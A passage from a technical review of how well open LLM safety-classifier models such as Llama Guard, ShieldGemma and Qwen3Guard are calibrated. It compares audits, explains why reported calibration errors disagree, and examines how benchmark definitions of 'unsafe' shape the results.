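| NemoGuard | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.01 | 0.0 |

The unsafe prompt changed Qwen3Guard's verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" on a net 106 of the 250 safe replies. The verdicts of ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard hardly changed. Both have separate input templates for prompts and responses, which Lek and colleagues say avoids the problem by design. NemoGuard is the stronger evidence for this, because ShieldGemma labels so little as unsafe that its verdicts would rarely change anyway, whereas NemoGuard is among the better guards at catching harmful replies.

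The swapped pairs may exaggerate how much leakage matters in normal use, because a reply to one question can look odd after another. SafeRLHF is a more natural test. Lek and colleagues kept only prompts that have both a safe and an unsafe reply, so a guard that judged only the prompt could do no better than chance. If half of the replies are unsafe, WildGuard's F1 of 92.4% means that it wrongly flags at most 16% of the safe ones, and Qwen3Guard's 89.7% means at most 23%. Both limits are well below the rates in the swap experiment. These guards therefore take the reply into account, but the prompt can outweigh it.

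Leakage probably also explains why Llama Guard 3 flags 35.3% of the safe replies in HarmBench but only 3.5% of those in WildGuardMix. The safe replies in HarmBench follow harmful requests, whereas more than half of the prompts in WildGuardMix are harmless. The two earlier Llama Guards also flag far more of the safe replies in HarmBench (12.9% against 0.8%, and 19.3% against 3.1%). Llama Guard 3's ECE on the HarmBench replies falls by six points when it is given the rewritten request instead of the plain one, as we'd expect if a recognisable harmful request were raising its scores. Some of the flagged replies may just be borderline, though.

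### How to read a response score

A high unsafe score on a reply may partly reflect harm in the prompt. An operator who checks both messages and treats the two high scores as independent evidence would then count some of the same evidence twice. This mistake can cause many false alarms when most harmful requests get safe answers. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports that if a reply were flagged whenever its prompt had any level of harm, only 12.8% of the flags would be correct. This rule would also miss all 32 harmful replies that followed harmless prompts.

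The consequences of flagging a refusal depend on how the score is used. If the software replaces the flagged refusal with a stock one, the user loses little, except perhaps a helpful explanation. If a researcher uses the guard to count how often attacks succeed, every flagged refusal counts as a success, and the chatbot looks less safe than it is.

A low ECE doesn't rule out leakage. WildGuard's scores change a lot when prompts are swapped, yet its ECE is only 2.1% on XSTest-Response and 6.0% on SafeRLHF, while the ShieldGemmas' scores barely change and their ECEs on SafeRLHF are 21% to 35%. Pooling replies to harmful and harmless prompts can also hide the problem. Suppose a guard assigns a 90% probability of being unsafe to 100 replies to harmful prompts and 100 replies to harmless ones. If 80 of the replies to harmful prompts and all of the replies to harmless prompts are unsafe, the scores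 are perfectly calibrated overall, but ten points too high after harmful prompts and ten points too low after harmless ones.

Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it adjusts equal scores in the same way whatever the prompt was. An operator with enough labelled conversations could instead measure and correct calibration separately for replies to flagged and unflagged prompts. This would take a lot of labelling, since harmful replies to unflagged prompts are rare.

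## Are newer or larger guard models better calibrated?

Newer and larger guard models are not reliably better calibrated. The average calibration error on prompts fell with each of the first three Llama Guard releases, but almost all of the improvement came from two test sets that contain only unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 4 is worse calibrated than Llama Guard 3. Larger models are better calibrated in some families but not in others. Guards trained on prompts and responses have much larger errors when they judge the actions of AI agents or apply an unfamiliar written policy, though a training term aimed at calibration has reduced those errors in one small guard.

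### The first three Llama Guards

Liu and colleagues tested the first three releases on the same data. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Test data | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven prompt sets, average | 28.5 | 22.9 | 16.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (unsafe prompts only) | 32.6 | 26.5 | 7.6 |
| HarmBench prompts (unsafe prompts only) | 68.1 | 30.3 | 8.8 |
| Five mixed prompt sets, average | 19.7 | 20.7 | 19.2 |
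| Four response sets, average | 22.7 | 23.2 | 24.0 |

The average for prompts fell by 12.4 percentage points between the first and third releases of Llama Guard, and the two unsafe-only sets account for 12.0 of those points. Llama Guard 3 misses far fewer HarmBench prompts than the first release did, but better detection doesn't mean that its probabilities became more trustworthy.

Llama Guard 3's average ECE on the five mixed sets is almost the same as the first release's. Its ECE is about 7 points lower on XSTest and 8 points lower on WildGuardMix, but 3 to 5 points higher on OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and the Aegis prompts.

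For responses, ECE rose with each release on three of the four sets and fell on WildGuardMix, from 14.2% to 11.1%. The rise on the HarmBench replies, from 23.2% to 27.2%, may be partly because Llama Guard 3 tends to flag safe replies to harmful requests.

### Llama Guard 4's confident mistakes

Lek and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 on the same seven datasets. Llama Guard 4 has a higher ECE on six of them, and its average ECE is 12.7%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3. It is also slightly worse at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, with an average AUPRC of 84.1%, compared with 87.3%. The largest difference is in NLL, which is 1.69 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.47 for Llama Guard 3.

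If a guard gave every label 100% confidence, its ECE and Brier score would both equal its error rate. The two measures are nearly equal for Llama Guard 4 (ECE 12.7%, Brier score 0.127) and Llama Guard 3 (9.5% and 0.098). This rough comparison suggests that both guards are nearly certain of most of their labels, including the wrong ones, and that about 13% of Llama Guard 4's labels and 10% of Llama Guard 3's are wrong.

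Correct labels given with near certainty add almost nothing to NLL, so nearly all of it must come from the wrong ones. Dividing NLL by the estimated error rate gives about 5 per mistake for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. This means that when Llama Guard 3 is wrong, it typically gives the true label a probability of about 1 in 120, compared with around 1 in 500,000 for Llama Guard 4.

These are averages, so a few mistakes could be far more extreme than the rest. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so programs usually replace a probability that has rounded to zero with a tiny number, and the choice of number may also affect the averages.

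Either way, Llama Guard 4's overconfidence in its mistakes would be harder to correct with temperature scaling. A temperature of 5 would lower the confidence of Llama Guard 3's typical mistake from about 99% to 72%, but Llama Guard 4's only to about 93%.

The comparison doesn't show why the newer model is worse, because the size and the underlying model changed together. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists Llama Guard 3 as an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 and Llama Guard 4 as a 12-billion-parameter model based on Llama 4.

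### Does size help?

Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences. The table shows Lek and colleagues' averages for two families. The AUPRC averages cover six datasets, and the averages for the other measures also include PHTest's harmless prompts.

| Guard model | AUPRC (%) | ECE (%) | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.3 | 19.8 | 0.183 | 0.64 |
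| ShieldGemma 9B | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 71.8 | 16.1 | 0.166 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 92.7 | 16.6 | 0.136 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 94.0 | 14.2 | 0.118 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

In the Qwen3Guard family, every measure improves with size, but the gains are small. More than half of the drop in ECE comes from PHTest, where the larger models raise fewer false alarms. Without PHTest, the average ECE is 13.6% for the smallest model and 12.2% for the other two, so going from 4 to 8 billion parameters doesn't improve it.

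The middle-sized ShieldGemma, with 9 billion parameters, is the best calibrated of the three, but this pattern may come from how the models were run. In *ShieldGemma*, Google reports similar AUPRC for all three sizes, with 89% to 91% on OpenAI Moderation and 78% to 81% on ToxicChat. Lek and colleagues come close to those figures with the 9-billion-parameter model, but their results for the other two are 17 to 27 points lower. A different cutoff can't explain a gap in AUPRC. Some setting, such as the numerical precision or the wording of the policy, may have made the other two models perform worse, in which case their ECEs would be weak evidence of how size affects calibration.

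The BeaverTails results from Pinneri and Louizos show no consistent effect of size either. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has an ECE three points lower than the 1-billion-parameter version, but its lower error rate is enough to explain the difference. The larger Granite Guardian has an ECE four points higher than the smaller one, although it makes slightly fewer mistakes. The two ShieldGemma models have the same ECE.

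Further training affected Llama Guard 3's calibration more than size did. Pinneri and Louizos trained the small and large versions on reworded replies. The large model's ECE fell from 25.6% to 18.2%, and the small model's fell to 18.6%, below the large model's original figure. Adding temperature scaling lowered both to about 12%.

Very small guards may be less well calibrated. In the averages from Lek and colleagues, every guard with 4 billion parameters or fewer has a higher ECE than every guard with 5 to 12 billion. The pattern weakens when PHTest is excluded, because Llama Guard 4 then does slightly worse than the two smaller Qwen3Guard models. The comparison also mixes guards with different training data.

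Size doesn't predict detection well either. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 open guards on 79,331 texts and found a correlation of 0.21 between a guard's size (on a logarithmic scale) and the share of unsafe texts it caught. With 14 models, chance could easily produce a correlation that weak. The correlation is positive, so the data don't show that larger guards are worse, although the paper describes the relationship as inverse.

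### Agent records and written policies

Companies increasingly use guards on more than single prompts and replies. A guard may have to check the record of steps an AI agent took to carry out a task with software tools, where harm may appear only partway through. Operators may also want a guard to apply rules they wrote themselves instead of a fixed list of harms.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on three benchmarks of this kind. ATBench contains agent records, PolicyGuardBench pairs agent records with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs conversations with a written policy. The table gives ECE in percent, with F1 in brackets.

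| Guard model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 38.9 (7.3) | 32.3 (59.5) | 41.3 (13.2) |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 49.2 (9.8) | 41.4 (4.3) | 39.5 (56.7) |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 35.0 (8.3) | 37.6 (8.0) | 15.4 (70.4) |
| AgentDoG 4B | 33.6 (71.1) | 46.3 (60.6) | 44.7 (65.9) |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 45.0 (7.1) | 15.2 (87.6) | 8.2 (72.0) |
| UniGuard 0.6B, no calibration term | 26.4 (66.0) | 38.1 (66.8) | 25.4 (74.8) |
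| UniGuard 0.6B | 7.9 (66.4) | 10.0 (64.8) | 5.9 (74.9) |

Llama Guard 3 and the small Qwen3Guard have ECEs above 30% on all three benchmarks and miss most of the harm on at least one. Specialised training doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities. AgentDoG, a guard built for agent records, has the highest F1 on ATBench but an ECE of 33.6%.

UniGuard starts from the small Qwen3Guard and has the same number of parameters. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 labelled cases from public datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations and agent records, which gave 8,482 training examples. Part of the training rewards the guard for representing different versions of the same case in similar ways. A separate term adjusts its confidence:

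$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Bigl[0.2\,\max(0,\;c_i-r_i-0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\;r_i-c_i-0.05)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $c_i$ is the guard's confidence on one version of a case, and $r_i$ is the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions of that case. Suppose the guard labels an agent record with 95% confidence but gives the correct label a probability of only 60% when the same case appears as a prompt. Its confidence is 0.35 too high. Subtracting the tolerance of 0.05 leaves 0.30, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30², or 0.018. If the confidence were 60% and the probability 95%, the penalty would be half as large. Pham and colleagues penalise overconfidence more because a person can still review a case on which the guard is underconfident.

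Averaged over the three benchmarks, ECE fell from 43.4% for the small Qwen3Guard to 7.9% for UniGuard. Without the calibration term, UniGuard's ECE was 30.0% and its F1 was nearly the same. The term therefore accounts for about 22 of the 35 points, and most of the improvement didn't come from better detection.

Corrections applied after training also lowered calibration error, though by less than UniGuard did. Fitting a single temperature gave an average ECE of 18.5%. Thermometer, which trains a helper model to choose the temperature, reached 10.3%, only about two points higher than UniGuard.

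The comparison with the older guards is somewhat uneven. About 70% of UniGuard's training examples are agent records, so ATBench's format is new to it but the kind of input is not. The written policies are a stricter test because UniGuard's training data contained none.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a confidence cutoff carries over to new data. They chose cutoffs on their own development data so that each guard would decide at least 80% of cases without review. On the three benchmarks, UniGuard still decided 73% to 78% of cases, while the version without the calibration term decided only 34% to 42%. UniGuard's F1 on the cases it decided was lower, at 67% to 82% compared with 80% to 88% for the other version. Because the two versions decided different shares of the cases, these figures don't show which is better at identifying its own doubtful labels.

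Across eight tests on ordinary prompts and responses, UniGuard had the same average ECE, 6.5%, as the Qwen3Guard model it started from. Pham and colleagues also trained versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but they report only F1 scores for those, which are within about one point of the small model's.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard includes no measurement of calibration, although Liu and colleagues had asked developers for one a year earlier. The two models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, read a written policy and reason about it before labelling a text. The report gives accuracy on OpenAI's internal policies and F1 on two public datasets, where the larger model does no better than the smaller one. Most of its other tests are of the models as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against.

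Google's benchmark comparison for ShieldGemma uses F1 at the best threshold and AUPRC. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) leads with AUC, the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. Neither AUPRC nor AUC measures whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance that an item is unsafe.

Both developers nevertheless used model confidence to build their training data. Padhi and colleagues sent people 1,000 examples on which an early Granite Guardian was least certain. Google also favoured uncertain examples, using scores from an earlier general-purpose model, but kept 10% of the confident ones in case some were wrong.

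Calibration figures are easier to find for some newer guards from research groups, including LLaDA-Guard, UniGuard and the guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*. In each case, the developers measured their own model's calibration.

*ProbGuard* (2026) also reports ECE and Brier scores, but for a different task. ProbGuard reads the first few tokens of a chatbot's reply and predicts the risk that the full reply will be unsafe. Its ECE compares that prediction with an estimate of the risk instead of a safe or unsafe label, so the figures aren't comparable with those from the audits.

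Other 2026 releases include Octopus, with 14 billion parameters, and YuFeng-XGuard, with 0.6 or 8 billion. *TRACE* lists 2.8 million training examples for YuFeng-XGuard, about 200 times as many as for the first Llama Guard. The four audits cover neither family, so they can't show whether the extra data improved calibration.

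## Why do studies of the same model report different errors?

Studies of the same guard model report different errors mostly because they give it different policies, read its probability differently, or draw different items from a dataset with the same name. Differences in the number of bins and the sample size can explain only a small part of the gaps.

The table gives ECE in percent for the clearest conflicts.

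| Guard model and dataset | Liu and colleagues | Pinneri and Louizos | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, BeaverTails | 32.3 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| WildGuard, BeaverTails | 23.2 | – | 12.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, BeaverTails | – | 48.4 | 21.1 |
| Granite Guardian 2B, BeaverTails | – | 4.7 | 17.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, ToxicChat | 14.5 | – | 7.7 |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 19.8 | – | 8.0 |
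| Llama Guard 3 8B, XSTest | 13.9 | – | 7.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, SafeRLHF | 25.3 | – | 7.4 |

The three results for Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails agree fairly well. In every other row, the larger figure is at least 1.8 times the smaller.

### The same labels with different probabilities

Two studies report different ECEs for Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, 13.9% in one and 7.7% in the other, although the guard almost certainly gave the same labels in both. The error rates from Liu and colleagues imply that it missed 36 of the 200 unsafe prompts and flagged 7 of the 250 safe ones, which gives an F1 of 88.41%. Lek and colleagues report the same F1.

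The guard got 43 of 450 labels wrong, so its accuracy is 90.4%. If it is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. The lower ECE would then give a mean confidence of 98.2%, which is typical of this guard, but the higher one would give an impossible 104.3%. The higher figure must therefore include many underconfident predictions, or come from probabilities that don't match the labels.

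The two groups' F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 are also within about a point of each other on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and BeaverTails. Liu and colleagues report an ECE that is 5.7 to 6.9 points higher on all four datasets. Such a steady gap suggests that the groups calculated ECE differently, since different items or different mistakes would probably have made the gap vary more. Running the released code on XSTest, which has only 450 prompts, could help find the cause.

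The comparison is less direct for WildGuard because the first audit doesn't give WildGuard's error rates on these datasets. But two other groups found nearly the same F1 for it on ToxicChat, 70.6% in Lek and colleagues and 70.8% in Wang and Li (2025), whose *OpenGuardrails* presents a competing guard. The first audit's version of ToxicChat has 362 unsafe prompts among 2,853. With an F1 of 70.6% on that version, at most 301 labels (10.6%) can be wrong, so overconfidence alone can't produce the ECE of 19.8% that Liu and colleagues report. The same calculation for OpenAI Moderation gives at most 23.5% wrong labels, while the two published ECEs are 33.8% and 20.6%.

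The lower figures for WildGuard are therefore easier to believe, unless it behaved quite differently in the first audit. The BeaverTails figures may also differ because of how the testers handled the two answers WildGuard gives before its verdict on the reply. A tester must either let the model write those answers or supply them, and neither paper describes this step.

### Which policy did ShieldGemma apply?

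ShieldGemma scores text against one written policy at a time. To get a single safe-or-unsafe probability, a tester has to choose the policies and a rule for combining their scores. Liu and colleagues avoided this choice by leaving ShieldGemma out. The other two groups included it, but neither paper gives the policy text or the combination rule.

Lek and colleagues used ShieldGemma's official chat template, the standard wording that surrounds the text to be judged. The template doesn't show which policy they used, because Google tells users in the model card to supply the policy separately. Mozilla.ai's software for running ShieldGemma also leaves the policy to the user.

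In *Policy rules definition*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, AmenRa pointed out that ShieldGemma's technical report and model card gave early testers only the rule against hate speech. Ryan Mullins, one of the developers, then added the other rules to the model cards. But Google's *Model Page* describes the input as containing "a set of policies", so a tester might reasonably paste in all the rules at once.

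The combination rule can change the label as well as the confidence. Suppose ShieldGemma gives a reply scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four policies. Taking the highest score gives an unsafe probability of 0.3, so the reply counts as safe with 70% confidence. But if each score is calibrated and the violations are independent, the chance that the reply breaks at least one policy is

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.65$$

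and the reply counts as unsafe with 65% confidence. The highest score can never exceed the true chance of at least one violation when every single score is calibrated, so this rule tends to underestimate the risk.

The results from Pinneri and Louizos show roughly how ShieldGemma behaved in their test. They report an F1 of 61.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model and 61.7% for the smaller one. Their scores are probabilities of "safe", so "safe" is probably the positive label. A model that calls everything safe has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share $s$ of items that are safe. Its F1 is then

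$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

If 45% of the replies are safe, this gives 62%. In the BeaverTails sample from the first audit, 44.7% are safe, which gives 61.8%.

The larger model, with an accuracy of 47.6%, flagged somewhat more replies. At a base rate like the first audit's, its accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged about 8 of every 100 replies and caught about a tenth of the unsafe ones. If "unsafe" were the positive label, the same figures would imply that it flagged about 81 of every 100, including most of the safe ones. That would be very odd for ShieldGemma, which raised few false alarms in Hu's audit.

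Lek and colleagues report that the same model reaches an F1 of 68.8% for the "unsafe" label on BeaverTails, so it must catch at least 52% of the unsafe replies. A released model can catch a tenth of the unsafe replies in one study and half in another only if the input, the scoring or the data differ greatly. Both groups used BeaverTails, so the most likely causes are the policy and the combination rule.

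Pinneri and Louizos may have used only the hate speech rule. It was the only rule in Google's original documentation, and the replies they used to train their guards came from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. A model that checks only for hate speech should confidently pass most of the replies in BeaverTails, and most of the 48.4% ECE would then come from the mismatch between that rule and the dataset's labels. This explanation fits the figures, but confirming it would require the evaluation code.

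The F1 scores in Wang and Li help to show which results are unusual:

| F1 (%) | Lek and colleagues | Wang and Li |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B, ToxicChat | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, BeaverTails | 68.8 | 62.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B, ToxicChat | 30.2 | 72.9 |
| ShieldGemma 27B, BeaverTails | 28.5 | 67.6 |

These two studies report fairly similar errors for the 9-billion-parameter model, and Pinneri and Louizos's result is the outlier. For the largest model, the outlier is the result from Lek and colleagues, so that model's ECE of 35.5% on BeaverTails may also reflect the set-up more than the model. The ECE of 21.1% for the 9-billion-parameter model is the best available estimate on this dataset, though nobody can reproduce it without the policy text.

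### Turning Qwen3Guard's three verdicts into two

Qwen3Guard's third verdict, "controversial", counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. A calibration study needs one unsafe probability, and there are several ways to get it. Suppose the guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.40, "controversial" 0.35 and "unsafe" 0.25:

| Method | Unsafe probability | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
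| Strict, adding "controversial" to "unsafe" | 0.60 | unsafe | 0.60 |
| Loose, adding "controversial" to "safe" | 0.25 | safe | 0.75 |
| Dropping "controversial" and rescaling | 0.38 | safe | 0.62 |

In the strict row, the guard would normally write "safe" because that is the single most likely verdict, but the text counts as unsafe based on the sum. A tester who took labels from the written word and confidence from the sum would be checking the probabilities against the wrong labels. Lek and colleagues used strict mode but don't describe how they calculated the probability.

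The mode could change the measured ECE a great deal. Wang and Li give the 8-billion-parameter model an F1 of 68.9% on ToxicChat in strict mode, the same as in Lek and colleagues, and 82.8% in loose mode. With 362 unsafe prompts among 2,853, the loose-mode F1 implies an error rate of at most 5.3%. If the guard is overconfident throughout, its loose-mode ECE can't exceed that limit, whereas Lek and colleagues measured 12.0% in strict mode. On OpenAI Moderation, the loose-mode limit is 14.3%, and the measured strict-mode ECE is 26.9%. The calibration errors published for Qwen3Guard on these two datasets therefore come partly from counting "controversial" as unsafe. On the Aegis prompts, however, loose mode lowers F1 from 91.4% to 76.0%.

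Wang and Li go further and argue that Qwen3Guard's scores can't support a probability threshold at all, and that nobody can adjust its sensitivity continuously. Qwen3Guard's output begins with "Safety:" and then gives the verdict, the harm categories and sometimes whether the reply is a refusal, so they conclude that its first-token scores have no useful meaning. Their own guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, so its first-token scores give a probability directly.

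They are right about the first token, which belongs to the fixed heading and comes before any verdict. But the guard also computes scores for every possible token at the position after the heading, where it chooses between "Safe", "Controversial" and "Unsafe", so a tester can read the verdict's probability there. Qwen3Guard had the highest average AUPRC in Lek and colleagues' study, which it couldn't have achieved with meaningless scores. A high AUPRC doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated, but researchers can test that once they choose which position to read and how to treat "Controversial".

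### Bins, cut-off texts and different data

Liu and colleagues used 15 bins, while the other two groups don't give a number. Splitting a bin can raise ECE but never lower it, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within the larger bin. If a guard is overconfident in every bin, nothing cancels, so the number of bins makes no difference. The number of bins therefore explains little of the disagreement about Llama Guard 3, but it matters more for guards that are overconfident on some items and underconfident on others.

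The choice between sorting items into bins by confidence and by unsafe probability can matter more. The first section described a guard that gives 90% confidence to equal numbers of "unsafe" and "safe" labels, where 80% of the "unsafe" labels and 100% of the "safe" labels are right. Its ECE is zero if researchers sort by confidence. If they sort by unsafe probability, the two kinds of label fall into separate bins, each with a gap of ten points, so the ECE is 10%.

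Lek and colleagues sorted predictions by confidence, as the first audit did. Pinneri and Louizos describe sorting by predicted probability but comparing accuracy with confidence, which leaves their exact method unclear. If they did sort by unsafe probability, that would tend to raise their figures, so it wouldn't explain why their ECE for the smaller Granite Guardian is 4.7% when the other study found 17.6%.

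The labels for that guard differ too. The accuracy and F1 in Pinneri and Louizos imply an F1 of about 81% for the "unsafe" label, compared with 74.6% in Lek and colleagues. The two groups may have tested different releases. Pinneri and Louizos used version 3.1, while Lek and colleagues give the version as 3.1 in their model descriptions and 3.0 in their calibration results.

Truncating long texts can also change a result. If the harmful part of a reply comes after the cut, the guard classifies only the harmless opening, but the label describes the whole reply. Liu and colleagues limited replies to a length of 500 and shortened a few very long OpenAI Moderation prompts. They left the ToxicChat and XSTest prompts at full length, so truncation can't explain the differences on those two datasets.

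BeaverTails has more than one version. Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs at random from a test set of 33,400, and Pinneri and Louizos used a test set named 30k_test. Sampling error with 2,000 pairs would shift a guard's accuracy by about two points either way, far less than the gap of more than ten points in WildGuard's reported ECE.

SafeRLHF is a much worse case. Llama Guard 3's F1 on it is about 71% in the first audit, 88.6% in Lek and colleagues and 45.2% in Wang and Li. Lek and colleagues kept only prompts that have both a safe and an unsafe reply, whereas Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs at random. The three groups were in effect using different tests under one name, so nobody should read the drop in Llama Guard 3's ECE from 25.3% to 7.4% as a conflict about its calibration. (The figures in Wang and Li need some caution as well. Their own guard has an F1 of 95.4% on SafeRLHF,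 25 points above the next best, and it has no comparable lead on any other English dataset.)

### Why ProbGuard reports an error of 42% for Llama Guard 3

*ProbGuard* (August 2026) reports ECEs between 23% and 42% for Llama Guard 3, depending on the chatbot and the prompts. It treats the guard's score as the chance that a reply will turn out unsafe once it is finished, so these figures don't necessarily mean that the model is much worse calibrated than other studies found.

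To estimate the chance that a reply will end up unsafe, the researchers had a chatbot write the first ten tokens of the reply and then continue from that point 16 times. Their own classifier judged each finished reply. If 8 of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.5. To compute the ECE, they sorted the guard's scores for the ten-token openings into ten bins and compared each bin's average score with its average target.

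Suppose a reply begins "Here are the steps you would need to take to" and half of its possible continuations are unsafe. If a guard's score is meant to predict whether the full reply will be unsafe, as in ProbGuard, a score of 0.95 for this opening is 45 points too high. The same score could be perfectly calibrated for a finished reply that contains harmful instructions. Llama Guard 3's developers trained it to classify messages, which doesn't require predicting the rest of a reply.

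The results for the chatbot Gemma 2 suggest why Llama Guard 3 does so badly here. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 3's ECE is 42.2%, while ShieldGemma's is 5.7%. ShieldGemma usually gives low unsafe scores, so its small error suggests that few of Gemma 2's finished replies were unsafe. If so, Llama Guard 3 must have given high unsafe scores to the openings of many harmless replies. Prompt leakage would explain this, since ten tokens of a reply may not contain enough to outweigh an unsafe prompt.

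The 5.7% that *ProbGuard* reports for its ShieldGemma baseline is hard to compare with any other result because the paper doesn't name the policy used. It also cites the paper on ShieldGemma 2, Google's image model, though this is probably a slip in the reference list.

### What a study needs to state

A study should first report the exact input, including the model release, the chat template and the full text of every policy or list of harm categories. For ShieldGemma, the input probably matters more than all the other choices combined. The study should then name the verdict tokens and the position where it read their scores, and explain how it combined several policies or more than two verdicts.

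Researchers should describe the data just as precisely, because one dataset name can cover three different tests. They should publish the identifiers of the items they used, any length limit, and the rule that turned the original labels into "safe" and "unsafe". For ECE, they should give the number of bins and say whether they sorted predictions into bins by confidence or by unsafe probability. They should also report the error rate computed from the same probabilities.

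Many of these descriptions would matter less if studies published the unsafe probability and the label for every item. A file for 2,000 replies would need only 2,000 short rows, and anyone could use it to recalculate ECE with other bins or check the F1. Readers could also see whether two studies differ in a guard's labels or only in its probabilities.

Model developers could help by publishing a few inputs with their correct scores. Google provides sample code for scoring a text with ShieldGemma, and one version of the model card gives the expected result, about 0.731. A tester who gets a different score for that example knows, before measuring any calibration, that their set-up differs from Google's.

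## Can the benchmark labels support a claim about calibration?

The labels support only narrow claims about calibration. They can show that a guard's probabilities don't match the labels in one dataset, but part of that mismatch comes from the dataset's definition of "unsafe", how often its annotators disagreed, and which items its makers collected. On one set of prompts, changing only the definition of "unsafe" shifts Llama Guard 3's error rate by at least 16 percentage points.

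### Who decided what counts as unsafe

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF (which the audits call SafeRLHF) both come from Peking University. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired more than 70 crowdworkers to judge each question and answer as a pair against 14 categories of harm. A pair is safe only if it carries no risk in any category. The crowdworkers agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time, compared with about 51% for two people labelling at random at the dataset's base rate.

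Agreement was lower at first. The researchers and crowdworkers disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer is harmful, and about topics such as gun control and marijuana legalization. Asking about each of the 14 categories separately raised agreement by about 15%.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) labelled the newer dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, with 28 human annotators and AI, using 19 categories. They say this made the labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails, although differences between annotators still produced some inconsistent labels.

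The other datasets define "unsafe" differently again. The last column shows the share of unsafe items in the audit by Liu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Items | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Replies to provocative questions | Any of 14 kinds of harm | 55% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Replies to mostly machine-written prompts | Any of 19 kinds of harm | 50% |
| ToxicChat | Prompts from a public chatbot demo | Toxic content | 13% |
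| OpenAI Moderation | Prompts | Sexual content, hate, harassment, violence or self-harm | 31% |
| XSTest | Prompts, some of which only look dangerous | Requests a chatbot should refuse | 44% |
| WildGuardMix | Synthetic and real conversations, labelled by people | Harmful prompts or replies | 44% of prompts, 17% of replies |

BeaverTails defines "unsafe" unusually broadly. Its labelling guide includes strong opinions on political topics and teaching people to swear. OpenAI Moderation uses a much narrower definition, with no category for fraud, drugs or hacking. A guard that flags a request for help with money laundering may therefore be marked wrong on OpenAI Moderation and right on BeaverTails.

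### A guard that follows a different policy

Suppose a guard applies its own policy without error and gives every label 99% confidence. Its ECE is 1% when measured against that policy. Now suppose a dataset uses a broader policy, and 20% of its items are labeled unsafe even though the guard's policy allows them. The guard matches only 80% of the dataset's labels, so its ECE is 19% and it looks badly overconfident.

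Whether the guard is overconfident depends on which policy the operator wants to enforce. The operator can trust its 99% confidence for the guard's own policy, but not for the dataset's.

The results that Lek and colleagues report for the broadest and narrowest definitions fit this explanation:

| Guard model | ECE on OpenAI Moderation (%) | ECE on BeaverTails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 6.1 | 35.5 |
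| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.1 | 26.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 8.8 | 21.1 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 16.0 | 14.2 |
| WildGuard | 20.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.9 | 12.0 |

Guards that flag little do well on the narrow definition and badly on the broad one, and guards that flag a lot do the opposite. Across all thirteen guards in the study, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.65. If poor calibration were mainly a fixed property of each guard, we'd expect a positive correlation. The datasets also differ in base rate, and one contains prompts and the other replies, so the definition may not be the only cause.

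FlexBench is a cleaner test because it changes the definition of "safe" but keeps the same items. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) built it from 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies in existing datasets, including all six in the first table, and rated the severity of each item as benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The strict standard counts only benign items as safe. The moderate standard also allows low severity, and the loose standard allows both low and moderate severity.

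The table shows F1 in percent on the prompts. Each guard uses its normal verdicts throughout, so only the labels change between columns.

| Guard model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| WildGuard | 79.0 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Flagging every prompt | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

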